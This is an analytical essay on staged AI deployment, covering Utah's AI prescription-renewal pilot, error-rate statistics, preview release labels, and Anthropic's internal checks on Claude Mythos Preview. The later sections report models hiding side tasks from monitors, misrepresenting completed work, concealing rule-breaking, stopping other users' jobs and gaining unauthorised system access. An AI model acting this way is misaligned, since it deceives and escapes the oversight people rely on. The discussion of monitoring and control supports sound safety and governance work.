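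On the other hand, refills often involve no careful consultation even without the AI. The state's policy memorandum points out that doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue without much individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. Patients who cannot get a refill may stop taking a drug they need. But the memorandum concedes that these comparisons are incomplete, since a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face.

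The dispute changed the pilot. The memorandum proposed that Doctronic delete a clause disclaiming malpractice liability, ask extra safety questions before renewing blood thinners, and encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video appointment. The state narrowed the AI's authority by removing two drugs from the list, flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (which treats headaches). It also set up a joint working group with the board.

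About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefits, because the office had left most measures of benefit for the later phases. That order is understandable, but it means officials may have to decide whether to accept more risk before they know how much patients gain.

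*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) reported that in July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every refill and the company expected to move to full automation soon. The original 12-month term ended in October 2026. Late that month, the state's FAQ still listed October as the end date and described any continuation as the office's decision, not an automatic renewal. Meanwhile, the state had approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

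### How many clean cases are enough

A physician who reviews 250 renewals and finds no serious error has learned less than it might seem. If the true rate of serious errors were 1.2%, or about one in 83, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting 250 clean cases in a row. Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 1.2%. A simple approximation, known as the rule of three, gives this bound when there are no errors:

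95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean cases

| Clean cases in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors a month at that rate, with 2,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 24 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | About 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

The second row corresponds to Utah's original phases one and two together, counting one renewal per patient. The third row shows how many cases physicians would have to review to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000. At 2,000 renewals a month, reviewing those 30,000 cases would take 15 months if physicians checked every renewal, and more than 12 years if they checked 10%.

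The upper bound is the highest error rate that the evidence cannot comfortably rule out. It is not a prediction, and a system with 250 clean cases may never make a serious mistake. Whether the bound is acceptable depends on the harm an error could cause. An error rate of 1.2% might be tolerable for vitamin D but not for a blood thinner. The amended agreement allows a separate judgement for each group of drugs, but each judgement starts with only 250 cases and a bound of 1.2%.

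The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 30%, like the reviewers of the hypothetical permit tool, finding no serious errors in 250 cases gives an upper bound of about 4% on the serious error rate. Utah could measure the physicians' catch rate by planting errors.

Sampling makes errors even harder to find. Suppose Doctronic reaches phase three, handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in 0.1% of them, or two a month. If physicians review a random 10%, they will find an error about every five months, by which time the AI will have made about ten. With 5% sampling, they will find one about every ten months. Even at 10%, there is a 37% chance that they find none in the first five months.

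With the same sample, reviewers would be slow to notice that the system had become worse. If the error rate doubled to 0.2%, their chance of finding at least one error in a given month would rise only from 18% to 33%, so it could take them several months to distinguish the increase from bad luck.

Physicians could find more errors with the same effort by reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs, every case in which the patient reported a new symptom, and a smaller random sample of the rest, rather than choosing all cases at random. Reports from pharmacists and patients would add some of the cases the sample missed. The random sample is still necessary because only it can reveal errors in cases nobody thought were risky.

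### Why repeated looks produce false passes

A false pass occurs when a checkpoint widens the authority of a system that does not meet the standard. Each extra look at the evidence gives such a system another chance to pass by luck.

Suppose the AI advances after a block of 250 renewals with no serious error, and its true error rate is 1.2%, which is too high. It has about a 5% chance of passing on the first block. If the company can try again with a new block after each failure, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 23% over five blocks and 46% over twelve. This can happen without any cheating if the team keeps going until the results look good and then stops.

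Looking repeatedly at a growing total has a smaller effect, because each look reuses the data from the previous one, but it still matters. In a clinical trial of a drug that does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Five evenly spaced tests of the accumulating data raise that chance to about 14%, and ten to about 19%.

Clinical trials deal with this by planning in advance when to look at the data and requiring stronger evidence at each look. With five looks, the Pocock method requires a p-value below about 0.016 every time, instead of the usual 0.05. The O'Brien–Fleming method sets a very strict threshold at the early looks and loosens it to about 0.041 by the last. Another method, called alpha spending, divides the allowed 5% risk of a false positive among the looks, and researchers can use it even if they change the dates. A committee independent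 of the researchers usually examines the interim results.

An AI pilot can use a simpler version. If the state plans five looks, it can divide the 5% chance of a false pass equally, allowing 1% at each. Showing that the error rate is below 1.2% would then take about 384 clean cases instead of 250. This method is somewhat stricter than necessary when the looks share data, but anyone can do the calculation without special software.

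The pass mark also needs a rule for what happens after an error. If one serious error in a block of 250 cases resets the count, the company gets a fresh attempt with each new block. It would be better to keep the old cases and add more. With one error, it takes about 395 cases in total to keep the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate at 1.2%. The old cases should count only if the system is substantially the same. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which cases physicians considered overly cautious. That might help patients, but cases from before the change would be weak evidence about the additional renewals.

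Utah's amendment creates another kind of repeated look. If nine drug groups each had a 5% chance of a false pass, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one group wrongly advanced would be 37%. The state cannot calculate its actual risk of a false pass without a numerical pass mark.

These corrections apply to decisions to widen authority, not to checks for harm, where a false alarm usually wastes some time and money but a missed problem can injure someone. A pilot team can therefore check daily for reasons to stop and consider widening authority only twice a year. The main drawback is that too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore them.

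### Adjusting authority by formula

Utah's design changes the AI's authority in a few large steps. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting it continuously instead. His main application is investment, where an AI system recommends one portfolio and an established, independently tested method recommends another. The organisation combines them:

final decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × established method's recommendation

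The weight α is the AI's authority, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). If the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares and the established method recommends 40%, an α of 0.25 means the fund puts 50% into shares.

At each step, the policy uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the current market state from new evidence. It then picks, from a fixed list, the α with the highest expected gain after penalties for financial risk, relying on the AI when that estimate is uncertain, departing from the established method, and intervening. The calculation also accounts for how the current choice affects future decisions. The organisation sets the size of each penalty, so a cautious organisation can reduce the AI's authority without changing the AI.

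The penalty for shaky beliefs depends on a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + instability) × expected loss

Uncertainty runs from 0, when one state is assigned all the probability, to 1, when every state is assigned the same probability. Instability measures how far these probabilities have moved since the last step. Suppose there are two states, normal and bad, and the bad state causes a loss of 1 unit. If the estimated probability of the bad state has held steady at 10%, Belief-at-Risk is about 0.05. If new evidence raises that probability to 40%, Belief-at-Risk rises to about 0.51. The penalty for relying on the AI is Belief-at-Risk multiplied by α, so for a given α it becomes about 11 times as large, and α will tend to fall.

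A weakness of the formula is that Belief-at-Risk falls as uncertainty falls, even when the bad state is almost certain. If the policy assigns a 99% probability to being in the bad state, and that probability stays there, Belief-at-Risk falls back to about 0.08. The other penalties then have to keep the AI's authority low. Dixon notes that an organisation could substitute a different risk measure. Doing so would be wise where a known danger is worse than an uncertain one.

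Dixon tested the policy on simulated markets, with 500 runs for each level of AI quality:

| AI quality | Average yearly growth: established method | AI alone | Dixon's policy | Average worst fall: AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Good, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% | 34.8% | 12.5% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.1% | 9.9% |
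| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 14.5% | 10.1% |

The policy prevented most of the damage when the AI failed, but captured only about a third of the extra growth when the AI was perfect. With a bad AI, the investor would have done better to ignore it.

In a separate comparison with five simpler policies, Dixon's policy scored highest on a combined measure of value and risk when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, it came second to a rule that quickly moves back towards the established method. These results are encouraging but not surprising, because the combined measure penalises much of what the policy tries to avoid. On investment performance alone, the policy ranked, on average, no better than a simple rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

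When Dixon changed only the AI's stated confidence and not the evidence, the policy gave the AI exactly the same authority. That follows from the design, but the principle is sensible for any checkpoint, in finance or elsewhere, because an AI system's confidence in its own answers is no substitute for a record of how often it was right.

The policy would be hard to apply directly to prescriptions, because an investor can follow the AI 25% of the way but a renewal is either issued or not. Utah could instead adjust the share of renewals that physicians check before they are issued. A bigger obstacle is that the harm from a wrong renewal may take months to appear, or nobody may connect it with the renewal, whereas markets produce a result every day. A policy that learns only from reported harm could keep increasing the AI's authority because no reports have arrived yet.

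The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook uses an authorisation profile for agents. Such a profile is generally a written record of what an agent may do, and people change it by making a decision, not by recalculating a weight. Utah's agreement already contains most of what a profile for Doctronic would need. It allows the AI to renew the listed drugs for up to 90 days but not to start treatment or change a dose, and it requires the AI to pass a case to a physician when the information conflicts.

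A pharmacist or an auditor can read a profile and see immediately whether the AI has exceeded its authority, which is difficult with a weight that changes every day. But a profile can go out of date between reviews, whereas a formula can adjust authority as soon as the evidence changes. The two designs can work together if the formula can only reduce the authority the profile grants. For example, if errors rose among blood thinner renewals, the formula could automatically restore physician review before those renewals are issued, and only the state could remove it again.

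## When a preview or limited release of an AI model counts as deployment

Companies that build AI models also release them in stages, often to their own staff first, then to chosen outsiders, then to everyone. The label given to each stage can determine which safety duties apply, much as "pilot" does in a government department. The duty most often disputed is publishing a model card or system card, a report on how the company tested the model and what risks it found. Companies usually promise to publish one when they "deploy" or "release" a model, so a company may be able to delay the report by calling the release something else.

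### The labels and the duties tied to them

Developers have no shared definitions, but they tend to use the labels like this:

| Label | Who can use the model | What the developer is signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Often anyone | It wants feedback and may change or withdraw the model at short notice |
| Research preview | Anyone, or certain subscribers | The model is unfinished and its limits are not yet clear |
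| Limited access | People or organisations the developer has picked | The model is too risky, costly or unfinished for everyone |
| General availability | Anyone who accepts the terms, in supported countries | The model is a finished product with ongoing support |

"Experimental" and "research preview" describe how finished a model is, while the other two labels describe who can use it. An unfinished model can therefore have millions of users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022, and about two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

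Companies' safety policies impose requirements at different stages of release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 required a company body to approve the safety case for a model with certain dangerous capabilities before "general availability", but left unclear whether earlier releases needed approval. In September 2025 the company said these reviews take place before external launches, a broader term. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers frontier models that the company plans to deploy externally, and requires safeguards before it deploys the most capable ones. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a discussion of risk when it "publicly" deploys a much more capable model.

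OpenAI has not always published safety reports alongside its models. Nolan and Kahn (2025) note in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company published the system card for Deep Research, its research agent, weeks after first releasing it. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that OpenAI also declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". That reason concerns the model's abilities rather than its stage of release, but it also left the model without a safety report.

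### Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to the public for free, without publishing a model card. Google promoted it as its most capable model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

Google gave two different explanations for the missing card. On 2 April a spokesperson told the magazine Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no card because the company considered the release "experimental", which implied that a card was not yet due.

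Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when it began offering the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, describes the Preview as essentially the same model as the Experimental version. If so, mainly the label had changed by 16 April, and people had been using the model for three weeks before Google published the safety information.

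The first card was six pages long and did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. Google then published longer technical reports by the end of June, but they did not name the testers either.

In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the government agencies and other outside testers involved in each release.

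Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments. It also said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and other third parties had tested its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This answered a question about the Institute that Google had left open in April, but Google did not explain why an experimental release should be exempt from prompt reporting.

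Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had done so, and nobody has shown otherwise, so PauseAI accuses it of violating only the "spirit" of that commitment. PauseAI's stronger charge is that Google broke a separate promise to explain whether governments take part in its risk assessments, since the company did not answer direct questions about this in April. Google's statement in August weakens that charge, though it came five months after the release.

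The "experimental" defence is least convincing against the pledge that Google and other companies made at the White House in July 2023. They promised to publish reports for all major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art. A model that anyone can use for free is publicly released in any ordinary sense, whatever its label. But the pledge set no deadline, so Google could argue that a report three weeks late still honoured it. The timeline that the lawmakers requested would have closed that gap.

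Google has since handled at least one major preview better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, by publishing its documentation sooner. It launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview in November 2025, published a model card the same day, and released a separate report on severe risks that month. But publishing one model card promptly does not commit Google to doing the same for its next experimental release, so it is a weaker assurance than the definition the lawmakers wanted.

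### Claude Mythos Preview and its early partners

Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case because the public could not use it. Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against general release and offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work.

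Anthropic announced this programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic published a system card and a risk assessment the same day. According to the announcement, many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks".

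Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect the day of the internal release. When the company "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, the policy required it to publish a discussion of how the new model changed the report's analysis. The policy did not define public deployment.

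A blog post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic probably broke this rule. The argument runs as follows:

1. The policy requires a risk discussion when Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.
2. Mythos Preview is significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the previous Risk Report.
3. Anthropic treated the release of 7 April as a public deployment, because its system card cites this rule when it explains the release decision.
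4. That release went only to selected organisations, so a deployment can be public without being open to everyone.
5. The launch partners already had access weeks earlier, and no principled definition would count the wider group but leave them out.
6. The discussion was therefore due when the launch partners got access, and Anthropic published it weeks late.

Nobody disputes the first two steps, and Anthropic states the second outright. The fifth is also persuasive, because if access for 40 more organisations counts as public, it is hard to see why access for some of the world's largest technology companies does not. The critic points out that a misaligned model could do more damage from inside those companies than almost anywhere else.

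The third step is the weak one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states the rule more loosely, as applying "if we release a model", without the word "publicly". It confirms that the model is significantly more capable and summarises the risks. This suggests Anthropic thought the rule applied, but the card never calls the release a public deployment.

The best reply, from a commenter on the post, is that "public" means the general public. On this reading, the rule did not apply on either date, because neither the launch partners nor the other 40 organisations were the general public, and the paragraph in the system card was probably careless, perhaps copied from an earlier card or drafted when Anthropic still planned a general release. Other parts of the card support this reading. They describe Mythos Preview as the first model to get a system card without general commercial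 release, and explain that Anthropic considered it important to document the model "despite the lack of general access", which sounds more like a voluntary step than an obligation.

Other commenters objected that Anthropic should not benefit from its own vague wording. One complained that the company repeatedly implies a commitment and later relies on the literal text. Another noted that the reply leaves a large gap, because the policy covers public models and some internal ones but has no category for a model shared with outside partners.

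The policy's rule for internal models does not reliably fill that gap. It gave Anthropic 30 days to publish after "determining" that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. The critic is unsure whether Anthropic breached this rule. Anthropic judged the misalignment risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not be significant, and the policy set no deadline for determining this.

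On balance, the reply is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and the only evidence for a breach is one loosely worded paragraph. The gap in the risk assessment is more serious than the possible breach. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, left out dangers from external use because the model was not generally available. Two months later, when Anthropic made a related model generally available, it added two such dangers to its analysis. One was that the model might undermine research at other large AI developers. But the AI developers Google, Microsoft and Amazon were already among the partners in April. Restricting the model to cybersecurity work reduced that danger but may not have removed it.

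Later versions of the policy have not settled the question. The May 2026 revision changed the test for when Anthropic must publish risk updates between its regular reports, which now compares a model with every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed. But the duty still begins when the company "publicly" deploys a model, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, does not define the term. Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December 2026.

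Anthropic also decides for itself whether a new model is "significantly more capable". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the Risk Reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

### What the law counts as deployment

California and the European Union have written their own triggers into law, and neither depends on the word "public".

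California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. The developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also summarise in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

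Under the EU's AI Act, which uses the language of product law, a company places a general-purpose model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but for models that were on the market by that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply. For the most powerful models, the duties include testing, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also send a safety report to the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, normally by the time they place the model on the market. The public may see only a summary of that report.

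Neither law applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. The table shows how each would probably classify the two releases if it had applied throughout and the models were large enough to be covered:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, from 25 March 2025 | Mythos Preview's partners before 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's position | Experimental, so no card yet | None stated | A release that called for a risk discussion |
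| SB 53 | Deployed | Deployed, unless the main purpose was evaluation | Deployed |
| EU AI Act | On the market | On the market if Anthropic supplied it commercially in the EU | The same |

Google would have had a weak argument under SB 53 that an experimental release is a form of evaluation because the company uses the feedback to improve the model. People who use a free chatbot to write code or plan a holiday are not mainly evaluating it. Almost every software company also learns from its users, so if collecting feedback were enough, the exception for evaluation would cover most releases.

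For Mythos Preview the exception matters much more. Anthropic's risk assessment calls the early access a "limited research access program", which sounds like evaluation. But the launch partners' task was to find flaws in important software, and Anthropic's announcement described what they had found. A bank that uses a model to secure its own systems is using it, even if the developer also learns something. If such use was the main purpose of the early access, the transparency report was due when the first partner got access. If the early weeks were mainly a test of the model, the report was due by 7 April, when Anthropic published the system card. The contracts would help settle which purpose was the main one, but they are not public.

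In the EU, whether the release counts depends first on where Anthropic supplied the model. All eleven outside launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, though most also operate in Europe. If Anthropic supplied the model only for use in America, it did not place it on the EU market. If a partner's European office used it, the small number of customers would be no defence, because supply to a single customer can be enough. The EU's general guidance on product rules makes some allowance for pre-production units that a manufacturer hands over for testing, so Anthropic could make an argument similar to the one available in California.

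Both laws therefore cover limited releases that a rule about "public" deployment can leave out. They also make it harder for a developer to avoid a duty by changing what it calls a release, although developers now have a reason to describe early access as evaluation.

### Choosing a criterion

The two cases give different answers under each of the obvious criteria:

| Criterion | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | Mythos Preview's first partners | Main weakness |
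|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Deployed | Probably not deployed | Nobody knows the number until after release |
| Openness to the public | Deployed | Not deployed | A few users can have great power |
| Payment | Not deployed to free users | Depends on the contracts | Free use can do as much harm as paid use |
| What users can do with the model | Depends on test results | Deployed | The developer usually runs the tests |

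The number of users matters because each additional user is another chance for a mistake or deliberate misuse. But the user count comes too late to trigger a report that should accompany the release. ChatGPT's first users were trying an unfinished research preview, and OpenAI could not have known how many more people would use it.

Openness to the public is the easiest criterion to check, since a journalist or regulator can try to sign up. The UK lawmakers chose it, and it would have made Google's card due on 25 March. But it would have exempted Mythos Preview completely, including its release on 7 April.

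Whether users pay is a poor test of deployment in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental was free, and Anthropic promised Glasswing participants up to $100 million in usage credits. The EU sensibly ruled out a payment test, which would reward companies for giving models away, as they often do to win customers.

What users can do with a model is the closest measure of its actual risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, shows how much this can differ from the number of users. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 is open to everyone, but when its safeguards detect a request in a risky area such as cybersecurity or biology, they block it or, in Anthropic's apps, pass it to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards, and only a few vetted partners can use it. A rule based on user numbers or openness would put heavier duties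 on Fable 5, although each Mythos 5 user can do more damage.

This criterion depends on measuring what users can do, and at the time of release the developer usually does the measuring. A developer that underestimates its model, deliberately or not, would also avoid the duty to report on it. The criterion is therefore better suited to deciding how thorough a report must be than whether one is required.

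SB 53's trigger, use by any third party, avoids most of these problems because a developer always knows when it first gives an outsider access. But if Anthropic had published a full report when the first partner logged in, attackers would have learned that a model could find flaws in major operating systems before the partners had time to fix those flaws. SB 53 lets developers redact reports to protect public safety or cybersecurity, but even a heavily redacted report reveals that the model exists.

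A two-step rule would deal with this better. The developer would send a confidential report to a regulator when anyone outside the company first uses the model for their own work. It would then publish a version of the report when the model opens to the public or after a fixed period such as 30 days, whichever comes first. Under this rule, Google would have had to publish its model card on 25 March 2025. Anthropic would have had to report to a regulator when the first partners began work, and would probably have had to publish around when it did.

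## Checks before a new model is used inside the company that built it

Claude Mythos Preview had been in use inside Anthropic for six weeks when the company announced it on 7 April 2026. This is called internal deployment, the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, before or without release to outsiders. The dispute over Anthropic's first outside partners was about when the company had to publish a report, but its own staff had begun to rely on the model before any partner had access.

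### How a model gains authority without customers

Developers let new models write code, run jobs on large computing clusters and help with safety research inside the company, so a mistake can damage systems that the whole company relies on. Internal use still looks like a pilot because the users are employees, many of them understand the technology, and no customer depends on the output.

According to Anthropic's alignment risk update, staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and the safeguards on released products, sometimes with little human involvement. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but the company concluded that it could not rely on limited permissions alone to rule out any of the six kinds of sabotage it considered, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden weaknesses in code, and corrupted training data for future models.

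A model can therefore affect people who never use it. If it puts a flaw into the code that trains its successor, the flaw can reach all of the successor's customers. If it helps write or grade safety tests, it influences which models pass them. The effect can also be more direct. In one example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Claude reported that a production release was healthy without properly checking it.

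Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases. That share does not measure decision authority, because engineers could in principle read and rewrite every line. But Pistillo and colleagues found that staff at such companies review almost none of what their agents do. That lack of review would be enough to classify a benefits tool as a production system.

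Safeguards built for the public product may also be missing from uses that customers never see. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) calls this the most serious disclosure in the company's August Risk Report.

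### The 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a new model version as soon as it judged the version ready, based on capability and safety tests during training. Early versions could go straight into coding agents, including ones that act without asking for approval at each step.

While training Mythos Preview, the company saw signs of a large jump in ability. It worried that the model might be misaligned (acting against its developer's intentions) and could damage internal systems. For the first time, the company held a new model back for 24 hours of testing before wide internal use.

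During that window, only a small testing group could use the model, and it was unavailable in agentic tools such as Claude Code. A team of alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, which Anthropic describes in the model's system card. They included:

- an automated audit of the model's behaviour in simulated situations, which the team also ran while suppressing the model's internal signs of knowing that it was in a test;
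- tests of whether it could evade safeguards, and whether it deliberately did badly on tests for dangerous abilities;
- a measurement of how much reasoning it could do without writing any of it down;
- a replay of a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents, with software monitoring the results;
- a review of its recent behaviour in training;
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal cryptographic keys or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

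The replay was the closest of these to a silent trial because it used real work, but staff had written the prompts for earlier models. Once they had Mythos Preview, they used it more broadly, gave it more access and checked on it less often, so the replayed week could not fully represent that use.

The team combined its findings into one recommendation. Research leaders reviewed it before lifting the block, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

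The review had a safe default, since the model stayed out of the agentic tools until someone approved its use there. The decision-makers were less independent than they could have been, because research leaders stand to benefit from a model that speeds up research. Anthropic also doesn't mention in its account any pass mark set in advance.

The review found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one test it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it.

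Less reassuringly, the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It also sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it had not or submitting mathematical proofs it had identified as wrong.

Anthropic calls the exercise a "coarse go/no-go check". A check with more than two outcomes might have suited these mixed findings better. For example, the company could have allowed the model in coding tools but required a person to approve each consequential action for the first few weeks. That would have slowed staff down, and they might have approved most requests without reading them, but the company would have had time to learn how the model behaved on real tasks.

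### What the review missed

The most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, the model published internal technical material that an employee had not wanted to make public. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped everyone else's similar jobs. In rare cases, it appeared to hide that it had broken a rule.

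Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and was not pursuing a hidden goal. It considers the risk to have been manageable, but concedes that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them internally, and that this kind of surprise "sets a concerning precedent".

The company's own review of the exercise explains much of the failure. The team had not rehearsed its tests on an earlier version, so it spent part of the short time available fixing problems. The simulations did not closely resemble long tasks on networked computers, where the worst behaviour later occurred. Limiting access to a few people reduced the risk but also the variety of work the model faced. The short deadline encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures.

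Rare behaviour would have been hard to find even with better tests. Anthropic puts attempts to conceal rule-breaking at fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions in internal testing. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a team would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing one case, and would then have to recognise it. At 1,000 realistic interactions a day, that would take about 300 days.

Small-scale trials with outside partners produced no reports of serious alignment incidents. This may reflect fewer interactions or weaker monitoring as much as better behaviour, so the trials were no substitute for the company's own checks.

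### Gates and monitoring

The missed incidents are a strong argument against treating a single review as proof that a model is safe. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that tests before deployment remain necessary but should no longer be the main form of control. They want more reliance on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. They also point out that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested, which makes good results in those tests less convincing.

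The argument is persuasive for rare mistakes that a company can detect and repair. Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response to incidents, and the final version behaved much better, though not perfectly. A check before internal use could not have produced that improvement, because the company needed the incidents to know what to fix.

Monitoring is a weaker defence against irreversible harm. If a model sends its weights to an outsider, an alert the next morning cannot recover them. A check before first use is most valuable for catching such actions, and the 24-hour review did test for them. Companies should therefore use this check to look for irreversible actions, then widen access gradually as monitored use provides evidence about everything else. Widening access also eases the conflict between keeping the testing group small and giving the model varied work.

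Anthropic considered the review worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools staff use. Anthropic's June system card includes a test of the model's honesty when it works on the company's internal infrastructure, along with evidence from pilot use and automated monitoring.

Monitoring also has gaps. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside organisation's environment. It found them through an investigation prompted by an OpenAI disclosure, not through live monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, where it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

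In its internal test environments, Anthropic has since added software that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person. It has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most, but not all, other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models. At the end of August, the company was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August Risk Report disclosed one case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

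Outsiders still know little about how often such problems occur. In a 2 September letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US Representative Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered when asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. The few dozen incidents with Mythos Preview are a partial answer at best, because they cover only one model up to early April.

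### A 30-day clock that the company starts

Outsiders cannot observe internal use, so they depend on the company to report it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Any model the company was deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically met this threshold.

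Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview 42 days after wide internal use began on 24 February. If it made the determination that day, the analysis was due by 26 March. If it made the determination on 8 March or later, it published on time. A reader who knows only the start date and the publication date cannot tell whether the company kept its promise.

The first day was arguably too early to start the clock, even though Anthropic was already worried enough to create a new kind of review. That worry justified testing, but it was not yet a conclusion, and the tests gave a broadly favourable result. The company also says it learned how risky the early versions were only through use.

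That defence is reasonable, but the rule gives more time to a company that tests poorly, because the company learns about risks later and the deadline starts running later. A company can also postpone an awkward report by not deciding whether the test is met. This can happen without bad faith when staff are busy and the test is as vague as "significant".

There is a good case for leaving the company some discretion. Developers produce many versions of a model, and most are never used outside the company. Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions it does not intend to release. A public report on each version would take time from the people who test for risks and might help thieves identify which models are worth stealing. A simple numerical trigger, such as a computing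 power threshold, could catch harmless versions and miss a smaller model with dangerous access. The company's researchers are also usually the first to know what a model can do.

The policy puts some checks on this discretion. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, let staff report breaches anonymously, and commission an outside review of its compliance with the main procedures roughly once a year. In the Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months, Anthropic must also discuss whether its past decisions to deploy riskier models internally still look reasonable.

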